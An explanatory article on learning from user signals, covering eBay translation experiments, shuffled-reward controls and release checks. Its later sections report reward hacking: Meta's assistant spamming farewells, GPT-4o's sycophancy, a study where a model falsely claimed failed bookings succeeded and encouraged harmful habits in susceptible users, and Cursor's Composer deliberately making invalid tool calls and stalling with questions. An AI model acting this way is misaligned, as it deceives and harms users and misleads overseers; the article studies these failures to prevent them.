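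For translated titles, a shop could combine kept purchases per view with buyers' stated reasons for returns, and compare two translations of the same product's title as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between return rates of 2% and 5%, it needs about 600 purchases with each translation, and it has to wait until the return period ends. The shop also needs to record the exact title each buyer saw, because it may have retranslated the listing by the time a parcel comes back.

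## Choose a reward and test that training uses it

Kreutzer and colleagues started with a translation model trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from sources such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles, none of which were product titles. eBay's logs held tens of thousands of titles with translations by the company's own production system. Training the model to imitate those translations would teach it what Spanish product titles look like, regardless of how shoppers had rated them. So the researchers needed controls to separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of training on the titles.

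### Four ways to train on the logs

In the formulas below, *y* is the logged Spanish translation of a title, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained would produce it, adjusted for length where the method requires.

The most direct method, *deterministic propensity matching* (DPM), weights each logged translation by its reward. Training takes the log in batches of 30 titles and tries to increase

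Σ *r*(*y*ᵢ) × *p̄*(*y*ᵢ), where *p̄*(*y*ᵢ) = *p*(*y*ᵢ) / Σ *p*(*y*ⱼ)

Both sums run over the batch. Star rewards are never negative, so without the division the model could raise the total by making every logged translation more probable, including the bad ones. With the division, one translation's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

Suppose a batch has two translations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0.5, and the model gives them equal probability. Each has a share of one half, so the weighted total reward is 0.75. If training doubles the probability of the first, the shares become 2/3 and 1/3 and the total rises to 0.83. If both had a reward of 1, the total would be 1 whatever the shares, so the model would learn nothing from the batch.

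DPM therefore learns only from differences between ratings. At eBay, 58% of the titles had five stars, so about a third of random pairs had no difference to learn from.

*Doubly controlled estimation* (DC) adds a reward model, so that training can use translations no shopper has seen. For each title, the model in training produces five new translations *y*′, and the reward model estimates their rewards, *r̂*. Training then tries to increase

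[*r*(*y*) − *r̂*(*y*)] × *p̄*(*y*) + Σ *r̂*(*y*′) × *p*(*y*′)

The first term corrects the reward model where it disagrees with the shoppers, and the second trains on its estimates. With a perfect reward model, the first term would vanish. (In practice, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted the average of past rewards in the first term instead of *r̂*(*y*).)

A simpler approach is to keep the best-rated translations and treat them as if a human translator had written them. The model can imitate them by increasing Σ log *p*(*y*), as in ordinary supervised training. Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from a combination they call MIX, in which the model also produces five translations of its own for each title and learns to prefer those closest to the logged one:

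λ log *p*(*y*) + Σ *q*(*y*′) × BLEU(*y*′, *y*)

The weights *q*(*y*′) are the model's probabilities for its five translations, raised to a small power to even them out and rescaled to add up to 1. The number λ, which sets the importance of imitation, is 0.5 in the paper's main text but 0.05 in its appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

The last method, W-MIX, replaces the BLEU score with a reward for each word that matches the shopper's query. Its second term is printed as

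Σ ∏ [*q*(*y*′ₜ) × match(*y*′ₜ)]

where the product runs over the words of a translation, and match is 1 or 0 as in eBay's formula for query match. Taken literally, this rewards only titles made up entirely of query words, because a single other word makes the product zero. Hardly any title would qualify. Training did make the model use more query words, so the code probably added up the words' contributions instead of multiplying them. The imitation term keeps the model from simply repeating the query.

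The four methods need different controls because only some of them can benefit from merely seeing titles:

| Method | What the reward decides | Can seeing titles help by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| DPM | Which logged translations gain probability at the expense of others | Hardly |
| DC | The same, and which new translations to favour | Hardly |
| MIX on the best-rated titles | Which translations to imitate | Yes |
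| W-MIX | Which words to favour while imitating | Yes |

### What the stars contributed

Kreutzer and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 product titles with human translations. The table includes the *edit rate* (lower is better), which is how many edits per 100 words it takes to turn the model's output into the human translation.

| Training on the star log | BLEU | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
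| DPM with the real stars | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| DPM with shuffled stars | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| DC with the real stars | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| MIX on titles with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| MIX on a random subset of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| MIX on all the titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |

Training on the real stars had the same effect on BLEU as training on randomly reassigned ones, and neither helped.

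Training on only the five-star titles raised BLEU by 5.97 points. A random subset of the same size raised it by 5.78, and using every title, including those with one star, raised it by 6.09. The differences between the three MIX models are not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing product titles, but a developer who had compared the five-star model only with the baseline would have attributed it to the shoppers' ratings.

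The random subset is a somewhat weak control because 55% of its titles also had five stars. If highly rated translations were better training data, this comparison would show only part of the advantage. A better test would train one model on the 29,348 titles with lower ratings and another on the same number of five-star titles. If the two models performed equally well, that would be stronger evidence that the star ratings don't identify better training data.

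The DC result is worse than its BLEU score suggests. The reward model's estimate of quality rose by 1.49 points, from 53.93, while the edit rate worsened by almost 7. This is reward hacking, and Kreutzer's thesis shows why it was easy. When she scrambled the word order of the baseline's translations, BLEU fell to 4.87 but the estimated reward dropped by only 0.6. Leaving the titles in English raised the estimate slightly, and the reward model still gave blank output a score of 28.89.

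### Could the method have learned from better ratings?

Failure to beat shuffled stars could mean either that the stars were uninformative or that DPM doesn't work. To find out which, Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the training with clean rewards. They had the baseline translate 62,162 titles and used each translation's BLEU score against a human reference as its reward.

| Training with simulated rewards | BLEU |
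|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.38 |
| DPM with shuffled rewards | 28.20 |
| DPM with the real rewards | 30.19 |
| DC with the real rewards | 31.11 |
| Online learning, with a reward for each new translation | 31.78 |
| Imitating the human references | 31.72 |

This time the real rewards beat the shuffled ones by two points, so the method can learn from a log about the same size as eBay's. This suggests that the star ratings were the problem.

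The comparison is imperfect because the baseline trained on its own translations in the simulation, while the star log contained another system's. The baseline may have assigned those translations low probability and had more difficulty learning from them. DPM also doesn't always improve on the baseline, even with clean rewards. On French-to-English news it scored 27.54, against 27.55 for the baseline, although DC reached 28.20. A closer test would keep the titles and translations of the star log and replace only the stars, for example with experts' grades. That would require far more grades than the 1,000 eBay collected.

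The study in which students graded 800 translations of TED talks should have included a shuffled control. Kreutzer explains that the reward model behind its best result also learned from 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores as rewards, and that training drew on these 80% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from BLEU rather than the students' grades. Retraining with the students' grades shuffled and the other examples unchanged would show how much.

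Some evidence supports using the students' grades. Weighting the 800 translations directly by their grades, with no reward model, raised BLEU by 0.5 points, the same gain as weighting them by simulated rewards. This result too would be more convincing alongside a run with shuffled grades.

### Did implicit feedback succeed?

Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that learning from star ratings failed and learning from implicit feedback succeeded. The table shows their results from the search log beside those of two other models. The researchers measured query match, shown as a percentage, on 2,000 searches kept out of training.

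| Training | BLEU | Edit rate | Query match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| MIX on all clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| MIX on clicked titles with every query word | 34.17 | 47.72 | Not reported |
| MIX on a random subset of the same size | 34.13 | 48.27 | Not reported |
| W-MIX on all clicked titles | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |
| MIX on the star log, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 47.97 | 62.92 |
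| MIX on human translations | 34.79 | 48.56 | 51.89 |

W-MIX beat the baseline by 6.14 BLEU points, but training on the same titles without the query reward beat it by 6.01. The paper describes the 0.13-point difference as statistically significant, while Kreutzer's later thesis says it is not. The query reward accounts for a larger share of the improvement in edit rate, about 1 point of 10.7.

The rise in query match from 63.21 to 68.12 is more convincing. It appeared on searches the model had not trained on, so the model had learned shoppers' vocabulary and could apply it to new titles. In this sense, training did use the reward. But the reward measures query match, so successful training should raise that score whether or not the translations improve. The model trained on human translations had the best BLEU score in the table, but its query match was 16 points lower than W-MIX's.

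Most of the improvement in query match didn't need the reward either. The logged titles contained 65.33% of the query words, and training the model to imitate them raised its query match from 45.96 to 63.21. The title for the drill with an attachment shows the effects of imitation and the reward separately. Training on all the clicked titles, without any query reward, changed the baseline's word for the drill from "perforadora" to "taladro", which one of the human translations also used. Only W-MIX corrected the word for the attachment.

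The clicks contributed even less than the queries. The log held only clicked titles, so the clicks filtered the data but gave training no contrast between good and bad titles. I see no sign that the filter helped, since about 160,000 clicked titles gave 34.39 BLEU and 69,412 titles from the star log gave 34.47. This comparison is only rough because the two logs cover different products. A proper one would need equal numbers of clicked and unclicked titles from the same results pages.

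BLEU may underrate W-MIX, because a model that learns the shoppers' word for a product loses points if the translator chose a different one. But W-MIX also introduced errors, as in the makeup brush and shoe box examples. The paper reports no evaluation of the final models by bilingual experts, who could have judged whether the gains outweighed the losses, and no live test of whether shoppers found products more easily.

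The experiment shows that a translation model can learn the words shoppers use from search queries, but it gives almost no evidence that clicks can improve translation.

### Recent systems trained on corrections

The same controls help in judging newer work. In the closest recent parallels in translation, models learn from *post-edits*, the corrections that professionals make to machine translations. A post-edit is much more informative than a star rating because it shows which words were wrong and what should replace them. It also comes from someone paid to read the source text, so these results don't carry over to shoppers' behaviour.

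In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025), Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues worked on business terms with several possible translations. The dictionary of the software company SAP has 27 German translations for "transfer", depending on whether somebody is moving data, goods or a phone call. The researchers collected 123,518 examples in which an editor had replaced one dictionary term with another, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them.

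| Training | Terms translated as the editor did |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
| Imitating the edited translations | 53.7% |
| The same, then more imitation with extra weight on the terms | 55.8% |
| The same, also learning to prefer the editor's version to the original | 56.3% |

As at eBay, most of the improvement came from imitation. The model in the third row is a useful control because it never saw the rejected translations, and contrasting good translations with bad ones added only half a point to its score. But unlike imitating an unrated eBay title, imitating a correction is a way of learning from feedback. Berger and colleagues could have separated the value of the corrections from the value of seeing SAP's texts by training another model on the uncorrected translations of the same sentences.

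*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) deals with a newer version of the logging-system problem. The post-edits were corrections to an old translation system's output. The model to be improved, a 120-billion-parameter language model, was already better than the edited translations in most respects, so imitating the edits could make it worse. The edits were still useful for style, where the new model was weak.

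The method makes both the old translation and its edited version less probable, but lowers the old one's probability more. It also penalises the model if its own original answer becomes less probable, and limits how much the model's predictions can change at each word. The main measure was the share of passages that another language model judged to pass all seven quality checks, which included accuracy, fluency and company style.

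| Training for English to Hindi | Change in passages passing every check | Change in BLEU against the post-edits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the edits | +1.8 points | +8.4 |
| Standard preference training | −0.4 | +1.7 |
| Amazon's method without the word-level limit | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Amazon's full method | +14.9 | −1.0 |

These controls are much better than eBay's. Professional translators checked 2,000 passages and found an overall gain of 13.8 points, close to the automatic judge's figure. They also found a 3.5-point fall in accuracy, hidden by the overall gain and due mostly to minor passages left untranslated.

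The BLEU scores in the last column are misleading because the reference translations were edits of the old system's output. They rank the imitating model first and the best model last. Editors had changed as little as they could, and 55% of the training edits were closer to the old translation than to the new model's, while 24% were closer to the new model's.

The method lowers the probability of both versions of each passage, so it may work partly by moving the model away from the old system's formal vocabulary, regardless of which version the editor preferred. It would still be worth testing this with a shuffled control, which randomly swaps the two versions in half of the examples.

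Corrections can also come from ordinary users. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies training on the changes people make to text from coding and writing assistants. The company gets these edits for free, but the people who made them may not want the same things as the model's later users. It therefore makes sense to test the model on users whose edits were not used in training.

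*Cost-Effective E-Commerce Catalog Translation at Scale Ensuring Named Entity Protection* (Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Yero Salazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Walmart catalogue translation system that relies on a large language model and linguists, rather than user engagement, for quality control. The large model writes the training translations for smaller, cheaper models, and the linguists write rules to correct recurring errors. Walmart did use engagement data for an earlier system that translated shoppers' queries. That system improved a measure of search ranking by 70%, but the figure also includes the effects of extra synthetic data and a classifier that decided which queries to translate.

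### Run the controls

A developer with a log of user signals can test a reward in this order:

1. Train a model on the logged outputs with no rewards at all. This measures what the model gains from seeing the right kind of text.
2. Train with the real rewards and with shuffled ones, keeping the starting model, data and settings the same.
3. If the reward selects which outputs to imitate, compare the selected outputs with a random subset of equal size, and with an equal number of the lowest-rated ones.
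4. If the real rewards don't help, repeat the training with rewards known to be good, to check that the method can learn.
5. Compare the models on an outcome that played no part in the reward.
6. Ask experts to compare the outputs without knowing which model produced them.

The first comparison can be hard to beat. In the 2017 competition on learning from simulated feedback, the best average score per sentence among the finishers listed in Kreutzer's thesis was about 0.191. The system that achieved it did not learn from the scores, but its team had adapted it to product text in advance. The best system that did learn from the scores averaged 0.183. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of a good starting system, Sokolov and colleagues inserted the same 4,000 sentences at 12 points in the competition and tracked how each system's translations of them changed.

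One shuffled run is not enough, because two runs with different random seeds can differ by a few tenths of a BLEU point. With several, the developer can calculate how often chance alone would do as well:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

If the real run does better than all 19 shuffled runs, *p* is 1/20, the usual threshold for significance. If 20 full training runs cost too much, the developer can use a smaller model or a sample of the log.

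The test is also fairer if the developer shuffles stars within each product category rather than across the whole log. If shoppers give more stars to jewellery than to car parts, shuffling across the whole log destroys this pattern, so the real stars could beat the shuffled ones by teaching the model about jewellery. Shuffling within categories keeps the pattern in both runs. For W-MIX, the developer would exchange queries between similar products. If a bicycle lock's title did just as well with the query for another bicycle lock, the model would have learned general vocabulary for locks. If even a query for shoes worked just as well, the gain would have to come from words as common as "para".

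Beating shuffled rewards shows only that the real rewards contain something the model can learn. That could still be the wrong thing, so the outcome has to be independent. Query match is not independent for W-MIX, and BLEU against post-edits favours models that imitate the old system. Walmart's weekly checks have a similar weakness. Its own quality measure agrees closely with BLEU for product titles (*r* = 0.84), but both use a large language model's translations as the reference, and the smaller models learned from such translations too. An error that the large model makes consistently could pass every automatic check, so the linguists who inspect the live site are a better safeguard.

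Experts should compare W-MIX with MIX, the model trained on the same log without the reward, on titles that the two translate differently, and score adequacy and fluency separately. They would almost certainly prefer W-MIX to the baseline, but that result would not measure the value of the queries. If experts prefer one model's title 60% of the time, about 200 titles, not counting ties, give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. A 55% preference requires about 780. The developer should also report how often W-MIX and MIX produce different translations, since even a clear preference matters little if it affects one title in a hundred.

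## Limit optimisation and decide on release

Optimising a reward too strongly can make a model worse, even if that reward beats shuffled rewards and tracked quality well in the log.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Training raises the reward in whatever way is easiest. More accurate answers require knowledge the model may not have, but it can always end each answer with a warm goodbye.

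Suppose users' approval of an answer is the sum of its quality and its warmth, and the two vary independently. Across a log, quality varies a lot, partly because some requests are harder than others. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and warmth 0.3, approval is an excellent guide to quality:

correlation across the log = 1 / √(1² + 0.3²) = 0.96

Training typically compares several answers by the same model to the same request, and these are often about equally good. If the standard deviation of quality among them is only 0.2, while warmth still varies by 0.3, the correlation falls:

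correlation among answers to one request = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.55

Picking the answer with the highest approval now selects mainly for warmth, which accounts for 0.09/0.13 = 69% of the expected gain. After many rounds, the model may be unable to make its answers any better, but it can always make them warmer. An expert audit of a reward should therefore include several answers to the same request.

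The feature that easily raises the reward may be one that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the reward was not a user signal. OpenAI used a reward for playful style to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to answers written without the personality, although the reward had never applied to them.

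### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues describe a Meta experiment that trained an assistant to earn more hearts. They chose hearts after comparing three signals with *retention*, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Hearts had the strongest positive association with retention, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative one. The analysis controlled for how many prompts and image requests people made on their first day.

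This doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back. Some people enjoy chatting with a machine, and they may give hearts and come back regardless of what the model says.

The reward model predicted hearts well, and would score a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. The researchers also ran ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and compared their average scores with changes in how often live users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly on hearts, so the test did not cover the effects of doing so.

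For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on hearts differed.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart reward model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
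| Live heart rate, compared with the baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart model's scores rose by 18% and 33%, roughly in line with the live results, so the model still predicted hearts after the assistant had trained on it. The problem was that hearts were a poor measure of quality.

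Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point on this kind of scale is arbitrary. The helpfulness model learned from annotators' choices between pairs of answers. In the standard version of that method, if two answers' scores differ by *d*, annotators prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*). If Meta's scores follow this scale, annotators would choose a typical baseline answer over a moderate one about 52% of the time, and over an aggressive one about 56% of the time.

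The farewells came from a confound in the log. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye more often. The aggressive version sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish or "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

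"Bye" was the most visible hack but probably contributed little to the extra hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version wrote about 20,800 more farewells than the baseline. If those farewells received hearts at a rate of 0.2%, twice the average, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where some users may want a warmer assistant.

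The heart model also penalised proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

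### How much 280 hearts can show

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. At a heart rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts:

| Version | Hearts per million prompts | Gain | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | | |
| Moderate | 1,097 | 97 | 7 to 187 |
| Aggressive | 1,280 | 280 | 187 to 374 |

The aggressive version's gain is clearly more than chance (*p* = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹), but the moderate version's is borderline (*p* = 0.034). Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave dozens of hearts. If this doubled the variance, the moderate version's *p* would rise to about 0.13, and only the aggressive version's gain would still be significant.

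Han and colleagues prefer the moderate version. They report no visible reward hacking in it, although it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. The evidence that it picked up this habit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it pleased users.

Even if the gain of 280 hearts were certain, it would involve only 0.028% of prompts. The test doesn't show whether the other users were happier, and Han and colleagues report no effect on retention, the outcome that led them to choose hearts.

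### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well with the users who tried it, so a larger A/B test would not have solved this problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the model's *sycophancy*, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It doesn't say that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem. OpenAI could have tested that reward's effect by retraining the model without it and keeping the other changes, but its account describes no such test.

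Before the launch, automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

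Press reports suggest that the warning was more explicit than OpenAI's account indicates. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times, describes a candidate known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the same article, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic.

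OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. If the employees are right about HH, daily returns counted in its favour, so retention would be a poor safeguard against flattery.

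### When a model singles out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. Harm to a small group could last much longer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, other language models played users who talked to it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

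In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Honest reports of the failure tended to get a thumbs-down. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits such as drug use and approved of answers that encouraged those habits. The model learned to give such answers within a few rounds.

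Most real people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible. Background descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

The model earns the most approval by treating the 2% differently from the other 98%, so feedback from the larger group doesn't outweigh feedback from the smaller one. Deliberately false feedback can influence a model despite honest ratings for a similar reason, but here nobody was trying to corrupt the model. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person grading it.

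The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful.** This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking scenario it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, and the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

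Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. The therapist trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently than it had before training. A language model judging conversations like those used in training could recognise blatant cases but sometimes missed subtler ones.

The experiments used only simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that one of their four scenarios, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The results also held for Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The experiments show what training can do when users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users would do so.

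Reading a few random conversations is a poor way to find this kind of harm. If it affects 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations with different users has a 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% chance of seeing no affected users. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would need to read 149 conversations, or about 15,000 if only 2 users in 10,000 are affected. Reviewers should therefore choose conversations with people who seem distressed or dependent, and compare the model's advice to them with its advice to others.

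### Live training of coding assistants

Cursor has published a detailed account of training on live user behaviour, including what went wrong. Live feedback supplements the main method for its coding model, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that resemble real ones as closely as possible. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor adds real users because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

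In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training raised the measure of edits that stayed in the project by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

Cursor also found two reward hacks. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

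The other hack was to ask unnecessary questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, and the share of replies with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Measuring success per request helps expose this kind of avoidance. Suppose one assistant edits code for all 100 requests it receives, and 80 of the edits last. Another receives the same requests but attempts only the 50 easiest, and 47 of its edits last. The second has a higher success rate per edit, 94% against 80%, but it has helped with only 47 of the 100 requests.

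A model can also improve by making fewer suggestions. Cursor reports that live training of its Tab model led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79. They would get about the same amount of useful code and dismiss about 21 fewer bad suggestions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be noticed, because real users complain when the assistant fails them. This is plausible for code, which programmers can run, but less so for translations that shoppers can't check against the English title, or for flattery that chat users enjoy.

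A company can also train on user data without using people's reactions as rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI in 2026 on data that included trillions of tokens recording how people and coding agents work. The reinforcement learning it describes used specially constructed problems. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, so these accounts describe its practice before then.

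### Limit the signal during training

The simplest precaution is to train several versions with different weights on the user signal, including zero. Meta trained three. The middle version had a third of the aggressive version's weight on the user signal, and it produced about a third of the extra hearts and a little over a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. Meta's researchers would not have known this if they had trained only the baseline and the aggressive version.

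The developer should also cap the signal's share of the total reward. Adding a reward reduces the others' share even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's aggressive version, the weights added to 1.3, so helpfulness fell from 70% of the total to 54% even though its weight was still 0.7. OpenAI suspects that its main reward lost influence in a similar way.

If training adds several rewards into one score for each answer, each reward's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. A reward with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3 has as much influence as one with a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer should calculate the spread among answers to the same request, because those are the answers training compares.

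A stricter limit is to count the user signal only when an answer is good enough on other grounds:

reward = helpfulness + *w* × heart score, if helpfulness is above a threshold

reward = helpfulness, otherwise

Han and colleagues suggest a constraint of this kind for future work. They expect a helpfulness model to accept "bye" at the natural end of a conversation but not on every turn. The equivalent for eBay's titles would be to reward matching query words only if a separate check finds that the title has kept the product's details. The title for the makeup brushes would then get no reward for including "brochas" if it still translated "foundation" as a charity.

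Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Meta did this, and the farewells still increased, so the penalty slows reward hacking without preventing it. It helps to save copies of the model throughout training and measure each on something outside the reward. If expert grades rise until step 4,000 and then fall while the reward keeps rising, the copy from step 4,000 is the one to use. Williams and colleagues evaluated the copy with the highest reward because they expected developers to choose it.

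### Decide what can stop a launch

The team should agree before the live test which results would block a release. Afterwards it is tempting to explain away a bad result when the main number has gone up. The list should include measures that the reward doesn't contain:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare how often the old and new models use each word or habit | Farewells, goblins, fewer follow-up questions |
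| Count successes per request, including requests the model avoided | Broken tool calls, needless questions |
| Ask experts to grade both models' answers without knowing which is which | Pleasant answers that are less accurate |
| Describe disputes in which the user is clearly in the wrong | Flattery |
| Test requests that the model should refuse | Lost refusals |
| Report results separately for different kinds of users and requests | Harm to a small group |

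When a habit looks suspicious, the developer can compare answers to the same request with and without the habit and check which get higher rewards. OpenAI traced the goblins this way, and the same method would work for "bye".

The safety checks need enough data to detect a small loss of safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 11.4% to 12.8%, the rise seen in Meta's moderate version, the developer needs about 8,500 test prompts for each model. With a smaller test, the developer could easily miss the change and might report that safety was unaffected.

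The tests also have to stay out of the training data. Cursor runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, before releasing each live-trained version of Composer. An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the result out of its announcement and removed the code from the data for future models.

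Experts need the power to stop a launch even when the metrics are good. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases when qualitative evidence points to problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests are favourable. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

Some experts will object to changes that users have good reason to like, so an objection should pause the release until somebody has checked whether it is right. If a tester says that a model "feels off", the team can ask for examples, write a few hundred similar requests and compare the old and new models on them. Such a test of GPT-4o might have taken days, but the company released the model without it and then spent about as long withdrawing it.

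At a shop like eBay, some errors should block a release. If bilingual experts find that a new system gives the wrong voltage more often than the old one, extra clicks don't make up for it. The shop can weigh less serious errors, such as clumsy word order, against the gains.

A company that releases a new version every five hours has to automate most of its checks, because nobody can read hundreds of conversations for each release. If each version only has to be about as good as the one before, small losses can accumulate unnoticed. The company would make 144 releases in 30 days. If each were 0.2% worse than the last on some measure, a difference too small for most tests to detect, the total loss would be 1 − 0.998¹⁴⁴ = 25%. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed one from weeks earlier, have experts review the accumulated changes at regular intervals, and keep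 the old version ready to restore.
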